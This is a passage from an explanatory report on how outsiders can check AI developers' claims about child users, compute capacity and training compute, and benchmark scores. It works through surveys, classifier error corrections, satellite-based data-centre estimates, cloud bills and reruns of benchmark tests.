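Some of the shortfall comes from differences in how users were counted. The survey included anyone who had used a service since January, while the companies reported users in an average month, and Twitch counted only people who had watched for at least five minutes. For TikTok, the difference in time period could explain the whole shortfall only if about three in five of these account holders did not use the app in a typical month, which seems unlikely given its popularity.

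The survey has weaknesses too. eSafety recruited the children through parents who had joined an online panel, so the sample was not random and the true error is larger than the table's ranges. eSafety also warned that children might hide their use, since 38% had a parent's help with the survey and another 5% had a parent answer for them. Hidden use would make the companies' shortfall larger than the table shows.

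Instagram's figure for older teenagers suggests that its count of 13-to-15-year-olds was low partly because some children gave false birth dates. Instagram reported 738,000 users aged 16 and 17, but Australia had only about 630,000 people of that age, if those year groups were about as large as the younger ones. Some teenagers have second accounts, but those would have raised the younger count too. Meta, which owns Instagram, took the ages from what users entered at sign-up, so younger children who claimed to be older would explain both errors.

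eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said in eSafety's announcement of the report that the companies' figures "likely underestimate the true numbers" of users under 18.

Account deactivations in December 2025 support this. On 10 December a law took effect that requires ten platforms to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from having accounts. Cyber Daily reported almost 5 million deactivations that month. In 2024 seven services had together reported fewer than 1.6 million monthly users aged 13 to 15. The two lists of platforms differ, and some deactivated accounts could have been dormant or belonged to younger children or adults. The total is also about two accounts for every Australian aged 8 to 15, so it is not a count of children. But the companies evidently could identify many more accounts as belonging to under-16s than they had reported.

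### The same check on ChatGPT

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveys American teenagers, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, surveys children and parents. In a Pew survey published in December 2025, 59% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*. The United States has roughly 21 million people of that age, which implies about 12.4 million teenage users. A margin of error of three percentage points, typical for this kind of poll, would give a range of 11.8 to 13.0 million.

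The definition of a user creates more uncertainty than the sampling. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that 48% of teenagers used some chatbot at least several times a week, or three-quarters of the 64% who used one at all. If the same fraction applies to ChatGPT, between 9.3 million and 12.4 million teenagers used it every week.

If OpenAI published a count of weekly American users aged 13 to 17 for the same period, the decision rule described earlier would flag a count below about 8 million. This threshold is based on the middle of the range, about 10.7 million, and assumes a logarithmic error of 0.13 for the survey estimate, to allow for the definition, sampling and some untruthful answers, and 0.05 for OpenAI's count. A survey can therefore reveal much smaller errors in a reported count than the app-store estimates of ChatGPT's total audience can.

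A count of 6 million would not prove that OpenAI had misreported its records. Some teenagers use ChatGPT logged out or on a parent's account, and OpenAI's system may classify others as adults. Teenagers misclassified as adults matter most for safety, because they have accounts but lack the protections of teen mode.

The check is weak for services that few teenagers use. In Pew's survey, 3% of teenagers said they used Anthropic's Claude, which implies about 600,000 teenage users, although Anthropic's terms at the time required users to be at least 18. If 1% of respondents ticked boxes carelessly, their answers could account for a third of the reported Claude users.

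### Correcting an age classifier's count

A developer that estimates ages could publish the share of accounts its system flags as under 18. That share is not the share of children, because the system misses some children and flags some adults. Its sensitivity is the proportion of children it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of adults it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged share is therefore

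flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the system flags 10% of accounts, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share of accounts belonging to children is 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. Out of 1,000 accounts, 67 belong to children, and the system flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 adults, so nearly half of the flagged accounts belong to adults.

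Small changes in specificity greatly change the estimated number of children, because when a service has far more adults than children, even a low error rate means many adults are wrongly flagged as children.

| Specificity | True share of children if the system flags 10% of accounts (sensitivity 0.80) |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 2.8% |
| 0.95 | 6.7% |
| 0.98 | 10.3% |
| 0.99 | 11.4% |
| 1.00 | 12.5% |

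Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity fixed at 0.95, raising sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers the estimated true share only from 7.7% to 5.9%.

A developer can also change the share of accounts it flags by changing its system. If OpenAI made its system more cautious, more accounts would move into teen mode even if no more children were using ChatGPT. Comparing flagged accounts from one year to the next therefore requires the error rates for both years.

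OpenAI says on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rates there. Discord and Meta told eSafety in 2024 that they had not assessed the accuracy of their age-estimation tools.

Outsiders could measure the error rates of ChatGPT's age classification without OpenAI's help. The account settings show whether ChatGPT treats the user as under 18, so a survey firm could recruit people whose ages it has confirmed and ask them what their settings show. This would measure the errors that remain after any identity checks. If OpenAI reports the number of accounts in teen mode, these are the error rates needed to correct that number.

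The sample of adults would have to be large. If 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen adult users were classified correctly, the true share of children could be anywhere from about 5% to 8.3% because of sampling error in the specificity alone. With 10,000 adults, the range would narrow to between 6.1% and 7.2%. The firm would also need to include enough 18- and 19-year-olds, who probably behave most like younger teenagers.

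### App stores, schools and complaints

Apple and Google may soon hold another record of users' ages. In 2025 Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws requiring app stores to verify users' ages and pass an age category to app developers. A federal judge blocked the Texas law that December, days before it was due to take effect, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as enacted in 2025, applies from 1 January 2027. It requires operating system providers to ask for the user's age during device setup and to send apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.

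A regulator could ask Apple and Google how many devices in each age bracket had ChatGPT installed, and compare the answer with OpenAI's count. The device count would miss people who use only the website, and a phone passed from an adult to a child might still send an adult signal. California's law also relies on the age entered by the person setting up the device. A parent may be more truthful than a child, but eSafety found that 77% of the 8-to-12-year-olds with their own social media accounts had help setting them up, mostly from parents or carers.

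Schools know their pupils' ages, and many use filtering software that logs the websites pupils visit on school devices. These logs could show, for example, whether chatbot use is rising among 12-year-olds. But they don't cover phones or home computers, and a school that blocks ChatGPT will record almost no use even if many of its pupils use it elsewhere.

Complaints can show that a developer missed particular children, but not how many it missed in total. eSafety has asked adults who know of an under-16 with a social media account to report the account to the platform. The number of reports depends on how many adults notice and how easy it is to complain. In eSafety's survey, only 10% of the 8-to-12-year-olds with their own account said a service had shut one down in 2024 because they were under age. A low number of removals is therefore poor evidence that a service has few young children.

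### Privacy and the value of the check

To get better age data, companies must collect more information about all their users, including adults. Age prediction uses what people talk about and when, and identity checks require a face or a document that a thief could misuse. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor. Users had sent some of these photos to appeal decisions about their age. OpenAI's arrangement reduces this risk because Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Reddit avoided the risk by not collecting ages, but it could not tell eSafety how many children used its service.

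The argument for collecting more data is that a service cannot protect children it doesn't recognise. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, welcome separate experiences for minors but ask for evidence that OpenAI's protections work. An accurate count of the teenagers ChatGPT treats as adults would be part of that evidence.

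Checking how many users are children takes much less personal data than protecting each child. A regulator needs the developer's totals by age band, an anonymous survey, and error rates measured on a few thousand volunteers, with parents' consent for the younger ones. It does not need anyone's conversations or an ID from every user. The need for better statistics is a weak reason to require identity checks for everyone, though protecting children may justify them.

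## Checking compute: power, chips, cloud bills and cluster logs

A developer's statement about compute can refer to how much computing capacity the developer has, how many operations it used to train a particular model, or how it divided its capacity among training, research and serving customers. Outsiders can check capacity fairly well, because chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. A training run looks much like any other heavy use of the same chips, so outsiders need records from the cloud provider or the developer to check one. They depend almost entirely on the developer to learn how it divided its capacity among different uses.

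### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Backup diesel generators normally need a local air-quality permit, and the application often lists their number and power.

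Cooling equipment is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from features such as its type and the number and width of its fans. Three calculations follow:

- IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment, is the capacity of one cooling unit times the number of units, divided by an allowance for heat from other sources such as lighting.
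- The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. For most chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74, so a 500-watt chip takes up 870 watts.
- The number of H100-equivalents is the number of chips times the top speed of each, divided by the speed of an H100.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as much as double or as little as half the model's prediction. The errors were smaller in the cases where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips. There, the prediction was between 77% and 118% of the other figure. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

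Analysts can also compare several sources for one site. For OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on total power, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

The method does not work for every data centre. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, as are some substations in hot countries. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz objected that images give little information about the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The Federation's study cites this objection but argues that images are still good enough for tracking construction and making broad estimates of capacity.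 Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, found inconsistencies between companies' announcements and the images. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so the study is not fully independent of that project.

### Google's data centre in Omaha

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts. That is within 1% of the roughly 212 megawatts implied by the water flow stated in a permit.

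The estimate of IT power is less certain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts it at only 79 megawatts per building, or 237 for the three in operation. Lighting and power supplies could not account for a factor of 2.7. Google may have installed spare towers or may run them well below their limit. An analyst who wanted to use this estimate to challenge a Google figure would first have to explain the difference.

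Guessing the type of chip can cause an even larger error. Epoch AI usually has to infer it from which chips the owner had acquired about three months before a building opened. It estimates that the three buildings in Omaha have the same power, but that the first holds 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000. The third opened in mid-2026, when Google had more efficient chips. If Google filled it with the same mix as the second, the site has about 136,000 H100-equivalents instead of the estimated 199,000. The decision rule's worked example uses a logarithmic error of 0.15 for converting power into chips, which is too small for a site like this one.

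The images also do not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, as the user of the Omaha site, but marks this as speculative. Developers' contracts to rent from cloud companies at particular sites are often secret.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described a database of 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Because the database is incomplete, adding up the sites known to serve one developer gives only a minimum. That total can reveal that a developer has understated its capacity, but not that it has exaggerated it.

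### Chip sales and spending

Chip sales are a second source of data that does not depend on finding the buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the capacity of 2 million H100s.

Chip sales limit the total computing power that developers can have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Buyers need time to install them, so about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably used less than half the total, so a single developer could double the capacity it reports without coming near the limit.

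Comparing a developer's power capacity with its spending is a stricter test. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that this represents growth from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year. Media reports put OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025 at $16 billion, or about $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, which is a plausible rental price. The figures are therefore consistent, but the power figure came from OpenAI and the spending figure may have too, so the comparison mainly tests whether they agree with each other, rather than whether they are accurate.

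The same test gives a less consistent result for Anthropic. An internal OpenAI memo estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 74% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or OpenAI's estimate of its competitor may have been wrong.

Spending gives only a rough estimate of a developer's compute when the price it pays is unknown. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If all of that went on renting chips, it would pay for about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each, but only 1.5 million at $3.

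A developer's reported compute also depends on which chips it counts. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that OpenAI's figure presumably leaves out. Including them might add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of the compute that five large developers use, whoever owns it (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). These are totals that include research, training and inference (running finished models), according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so they cannot show how large any one training run was.

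### From chips to a training run

Suppose an analyst has established that a developer has 100,000 H100 chips and wants to know how large a model it could have trained in 90 days. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on numbers stored in 16 bits. In a large run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so the analyst assumes that they achieve 35% of that speed, which engineers call 35% utilisation. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so the total is

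100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations

Both the utilisation and the number format are guesses. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

| Number format | Utilisation | Operations in 90 days on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 35% | 2.7 × 10^26 |
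| 16-bit | 50% | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit | 35% | 5.4 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit | 100% | 15.4 × 10^26 |

The last row gives a physical limit, while the other limits depend on their assumptions. Any of them can help refute an exaggerated claim. For example, a developer that claimed to have trained a model with 20 × 10^26 operations on these chips in 90 days would be wrong no matter what its engineers had done.

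None of them can disprove a lower figure. At the rate in the first row, the chips would pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 33 days. A developer that reports a run of 0.5 × 10^26 may have trained the model for 17 days of a 90-day period and used the chips to answer customers' questions for the other 73. The building, the chips and much of the power bill would look the same if it had trained one model for all 90 days.

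### Anthropic's statement about Claude

Anthropic provided a check on outsiders' estimates of its training compute on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for common limits on AI development. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set performance records. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish made the same points that day, as described earlier, and clarified that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong.

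Vladimir Nesov, one of the outside estimators, replied there. Nesov had at first guessed that an earlier group of models, Claude Opus 4.x, took about 3 × 10^26 operations, based partly on what it would cost Anthropic to serve them. After the announcement, Nesov considered the possibility that the true figure was a quarter of that. The new guess halves the hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, and assumes 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which halves the operations again. One of the two halvings therefore came from an assumption about number formats that no satellite image or cloud bill would have settled.

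An error of that size makes the decision rule almost useless. If outside estimates of training compute have a standard deviation of 0.7 on the natural log scale (a factor of two), the rule flags a report only when the reported figure differs from the estimate by a factor of about four or more.

Anthropic's statement is also loosely worded. "Most" gives every model equal weight, so the statement would be true even if six small models fell below 10^26 and the four largest were far above it. Nesov thinks the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26.

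Capacity data cannot show whether Anthropic trained a particular model with more than 10^26 operations. If the company had a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI thinks likely, running them all together in 16-bit format at 35% utilisation would have produced 10^26 operations in a little over three days. A company with that much capacity could have trained any of its models with more operations than that or fewer.

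Amazon and Google, which rent chips to Anthropic, could check part of the statement. Their records would show how long Anthropic held each large group of chips. A group too small to have performed 10^26 operations before a model's release could not have trained that model alone. But Amazon and Google would need Anthropic's logs to connect a group of chips with a particular model.

An outside evaluator with access to those logs could do the whole check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that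 could help other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A similar arrangement could let an evaluator confirm that a model took less than 10^26 operations without publishing the number.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If it carries out the plan, those evaluators would be the obvious people to ask about its compute.

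Until then, Anthropic's incentives are some guide, though they conflict. A low figure makes its engineers look efficient and may keep a model outside California's reporting rules. But IT之家 reports that since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which would remove much of the legal advantage of a low figure. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, although it cannot see their training data.

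### What the statement means for compute thresholds

If Anthropic is right, a threshold of 10^26 operations misses some of the most capable models. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. According to McCandlish, relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation.

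Radar Digital gives an example of capability rising with little change in the first stage of training. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A threshold that counted only the first stage would have treated the three models as nearly the same.

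*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer examination, not as a precise measure of danger. It advises regulators to update them and combine them with other measures. Such a filter still works if the regulator sets the threshold low enough, but a lower threshold catches more models. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. That forecast may be too high if developers generally need less compute than outsiders assumed.

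The consequences are more serious for agreements to limit AI development, because many proposals rely on inspectors monitoring every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN argues that Anthropic's figures are a problem for such proposals, since smaller groups of chips, which are easier to hide, may be enough. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and that the strongest current models might need 10^26 operations or more even with the latest efficiency improvements. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this.

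### Bills, logs and power meters

A cloud provider's bill shows how many chips a customer held and for how long. Large customers usually reserve chips for months and pay for them whether or not they use them, so even an exact bill gives only a maximum for the number of operations they ran. This maximum is much tighter than one estimated from a satellite image, because the provider knows the number and type of its own chips.

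Allocation logs are more detailed. They come from the software that runs a cluster (a large group of linked chips), and they record which chips each job had and when it started and stopped. A log might show that one job had 20,000 chips for 40 days. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit format, that would be about 0.24 × 10^26 operations. If the provider runs the software, the log is a second-party record. But many large customers rent whole clusters and run the software themselves, which makes their logs self-reports too.

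Power readings help show whether the chips were busy. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, with brief drops in power when it saves its progress or a part fails. The power used to serve customers tends to rise and fall with the time of day. If a site drew only a third of its full power for three months, its chips cannot all have been training at full speed. A utility or building operator supplies the readings, so they are available even when the developer owns the chips.

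Under a 2026 proposal, cloud providers would report twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces US export controls. To check a training figure, the agency would need the reports to include the size and dates of each customer's largest jobs. A list of customers on two dates a year could miss a 33-day run, and a six-month total of chip-hours for each customer would mix the run with everything else the customer did.

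Developers that own their data centres would send the agency nothing under such a rule. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google DeepMind shares the rest with other parts of the company, and no outside invoice records how they divide it. Meta similarly divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

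Renting out a data centre can create an outside record of how much computing a developer uses. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. While xAI used the site itself, nobody else had a bill for it. Now xAI has a bill for Anthropic's use, but it competes with Anthropic, and its interests are hard to predict, like those of the providers discussed in the section on tax.

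### Subtracting the verified uses

Records of individual jobs make compute accounting possible. An inspector starts with the total computation a developer's chips could have done, subtracts the verified uses, and checks whether enough remains to hide a forbidden or unreported training run. Scher and Thiergart's register of chip use, described earlier, relies on the same idea.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. Inspectors verify that 6.5 million chip-days went to serving customers and 1.5 million to research, which leaves 1 million unaccounted for. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit format, the remaining chip-days are enough for only 0.3 × 10^26 operations. Even at 50% utilisation in 8-bit format, they are enough for only about 0.86 × 10^26, so the developer cannot have used these chips to train another model with more than 10^26 operations.

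This conclusion depends on knowing the number of chips almost exactly. If the inspectors had estimated the count from satellite images and the true number was 30% higher, the developer would have 2.7 million more chip-days. The remainder would nearly quadruple, from 1 million to 3.7 million chip-days, enough for 1.1 × 10^26 operations at the lower rate. Satellite estimates are therefore too rough for compute accounting, and inspectors would need sales records, bills or a physical count.

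Repeated operations can also make a developer's figure lower than its cloud provider's. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. If it does this for the whole model, the chips perform about a third more operations than the training itself requires. A developer that calculates compute from the size of the model and the amount of text might honestly report 0.8 × 10^26 operations when its chips performed almost 1.07 × 10^26. Breakdowns have a similar effect, because engineers restart a failed run from the last saved copy and repeat whatever came after it. Before comparing a developer's calculation with a provider's log, a regulator has to say whether repeated work counts.

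Repetition also makes the subtraction less reliable. An inspector may confirm that a declared job would take 1 million chip-days, but if much of the job repeats earlier calculations, the developer could have reused stored answers and run something else on the chips. Inspectors therefore need evidence that the chips did the declared work, as well as an estimate of how much compute it would take.

### How developers divide their compute

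In September 2026, Anthropic published a breakdown of its research computing for the week of 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute, and AI-driven research about 12%. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

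Outside records can confirm a developer's total computing much more easily than the share spent on each kind of work. A cloud provider could confirm how many chips Anthropic rented in July without knowing which jobs were about safety. The 6% for safety is also a share of research computing only, so safety's share of all computing on Anthropic's chips that week was smaller.

A single week is a short sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 of every 100 research chips and one large training run uses 50. If the run ends and those 50 chips move to serving customers, safety's share of research chips rises to 12%, even though the amount of safety work hasn't changed. Asking about several past dates, as suggested earlier, would reduce this problem.

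IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the share does not directly measure the company's overall effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. For example, a team of 50 people studying a finished model may use less compute in a year than one training run uses in a day.

In November 2026 Dean and Larsen proposed a scheme in which developers log what their chips do, classify the work by purpose, disclose the totals and have them audited. The order matters because an auditor can check a published total only if the logs already exist and the categories were fixed before anyone knew the result. Classification is the hardest step, and the one where a developer could most easily shift a figure without inventing data.

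Software can do some of the classifying from the pattern of a job's power and memory use. The public evidence comes largely from academic clusters. In 2022, researchers at MIT released records of thousands of labelled jobs from the university's SuperCloud cluster, and standard statistical methods correctly identified the type of neural network in most cases. Those jobs were much smaller than the training run of a modern chatbot, and nobody had tried to disguise them, so the results are weak evidence of how well a classifier would work on a developer's cluster.

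Even a good classifier would misestimate a small share. Suppose large training runs take 10% of a developer's chip-hours. A classifier that recognises 95% of those chip-hours and mistakes 5% of the rest for training would label 14% of the total as training, and about a third of that 14% would be something else. The correction used for age classifiers also applies here, if someone has measured the error rates on the same kind of cluster.

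Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers. During this stage, a model writes huge numbers of answers, which a program or another model scores. Writing these answers uses the chips in much the same way as replying to customers, so a classifier that sees only chip activity could mistake a large part of a training run for ordinary service. According to Anthropic, much of the recent progress has come from this stage.

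No such classifier could check the 6%. An experiment to make a model refuse dangerous requests and an experiment to make it better at coding may use the same software on the same chips and differ only in the text the model reads. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to read the code and research plans and talk to the staff. They would also need a rule for work that serves both purposes, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, because moving one large job of this kind from one category to the other could double the reported share.

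## Checking test results

Outsiders depend on a developer to learn how it divided its compute, but anyone who can use a released model can repeat many of the tests its developer reports. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If an outsider runs a benchmark on the same model under the same conditions as the developer, their scores should differ only by chance.

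### Copying the conditions of a test

The outsider has to match the developer's model version, questions, prompts, tools, number of attempts, scoring and the route requests take to the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* and its benchmarking guide give examples of how much these details can affect the results.

| Condition | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Questions | OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, because of technical problems |
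| Prompt and temperature (how random the answers are) | The average score of OpenAI's gpt-oss on a science test ranged from 74% to 80% |
| Scaffold or harness (the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent) | Changing it moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Scoring | One model scored 15% on a four-option test, worse than guessing, because it formatted its answers wrongly |
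| Access route | MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one |

Leaving out a few tasks can change a score by a few percentage points. A model that scores 75% on 477 of a benchmark's 500 tasks could score anywhere from about 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

Multiple attempts can make a score steadier or higher, depending on how the developer combines them. Anthropic averaged 25 runs of SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.6, which reduces random error but doesn't favour the model. OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers when it tested its o1 model on a mathematics contest, and the most common of 8 for o3. Such voting usually raises the score.

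Developers usually name the model and the benchmark but are more likely to leave out the prompts, sampling settings and tools. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports available, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were weak on examples of test material and elicitation conditions. The problem persisted in September 2026, when Marie (2026) complained in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that developers published coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling.

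The published score may also change. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026), Forlini used archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra to track its figures over two days. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some changes helped Anthropic, and OpenAI said it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimates. An outsider should save a dated copy of the claim before rerunning the test.

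Outside testers make mistakes too, and most of these mistakes lower the score. When Epoch AI ran open models through different hosting companies, some companies returned errors, empty replies or answers that stopped too soon. One company never received the instruction for how hard the model should think, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Until outside testers have ruled out faults like these, a score below the developer's is weak evidence that the developer exaggerated.

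### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For the comparison described earlier, Epoch AI took the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models came out between 2023 and 2025. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

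| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
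| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No difference exceeds one standard error, and Epoch AI found no sign that developers had raised their scores by voting among several answers.

Choosing one model per developer left out at least one large mismatch. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. That gap is more than three standard errors. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature.

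By late 2026 the best models were scoring close to 100% on the test. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, an online leaderboard, lists a score of 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon from an Epoch AI run in October. LabIndex, a similar site, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions, or 16 of the 198, may be invalid. Gemini missed only about seven questions, so it must have matched the answer key on at least nine of those 16. It may have interpreted badly worded questions correctly, its training data may have included leaked answers, or the 8% estimate may be too high. A developer has little room to exaggerate when scores are this close to the maximum, so a match between its figure and an independent one is weak evidence that its figures on harder tests are accurate.

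Two correct scores on the same test can differ widely, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test. OpenAI reported 99.99% for Astra. The Arc Prize Foundation, which created the test, measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with its standard one, according to Forlini. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figure and the foundation's 63% might suspect fraud, although the foundation had effectively reproduced OpenAI's result.

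### How large a gap chance can explain

For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a score of 85% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. It describes how much the score would vary if the test used a different 198 questions of the same kind.

An outsider who reruns the test uses the same questions, so luck in choosing them affects both scores equally, and the relevant error is the variation between runs. Suppose a model taking a 200-question test always answers 80% of the questions correctly, always gets 10% wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 10%. It averages 85%, but only 20 answers can change between right and wrong from one run to the next. The standard deviation between runs is √(20 × 0.25), or about 2.2 questions, which is 1.1 percentage points.

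| Error used in the comparison | Smallest gap flagged, at 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|
| Sampling of questions, as in the formula | 5.0 points |
| Between runs: one run each | 3.1 points |
| Between runs: one reported run against an average of 16 | 2.3 points |
| Between runs: two averages of 16 | 0.8 points |

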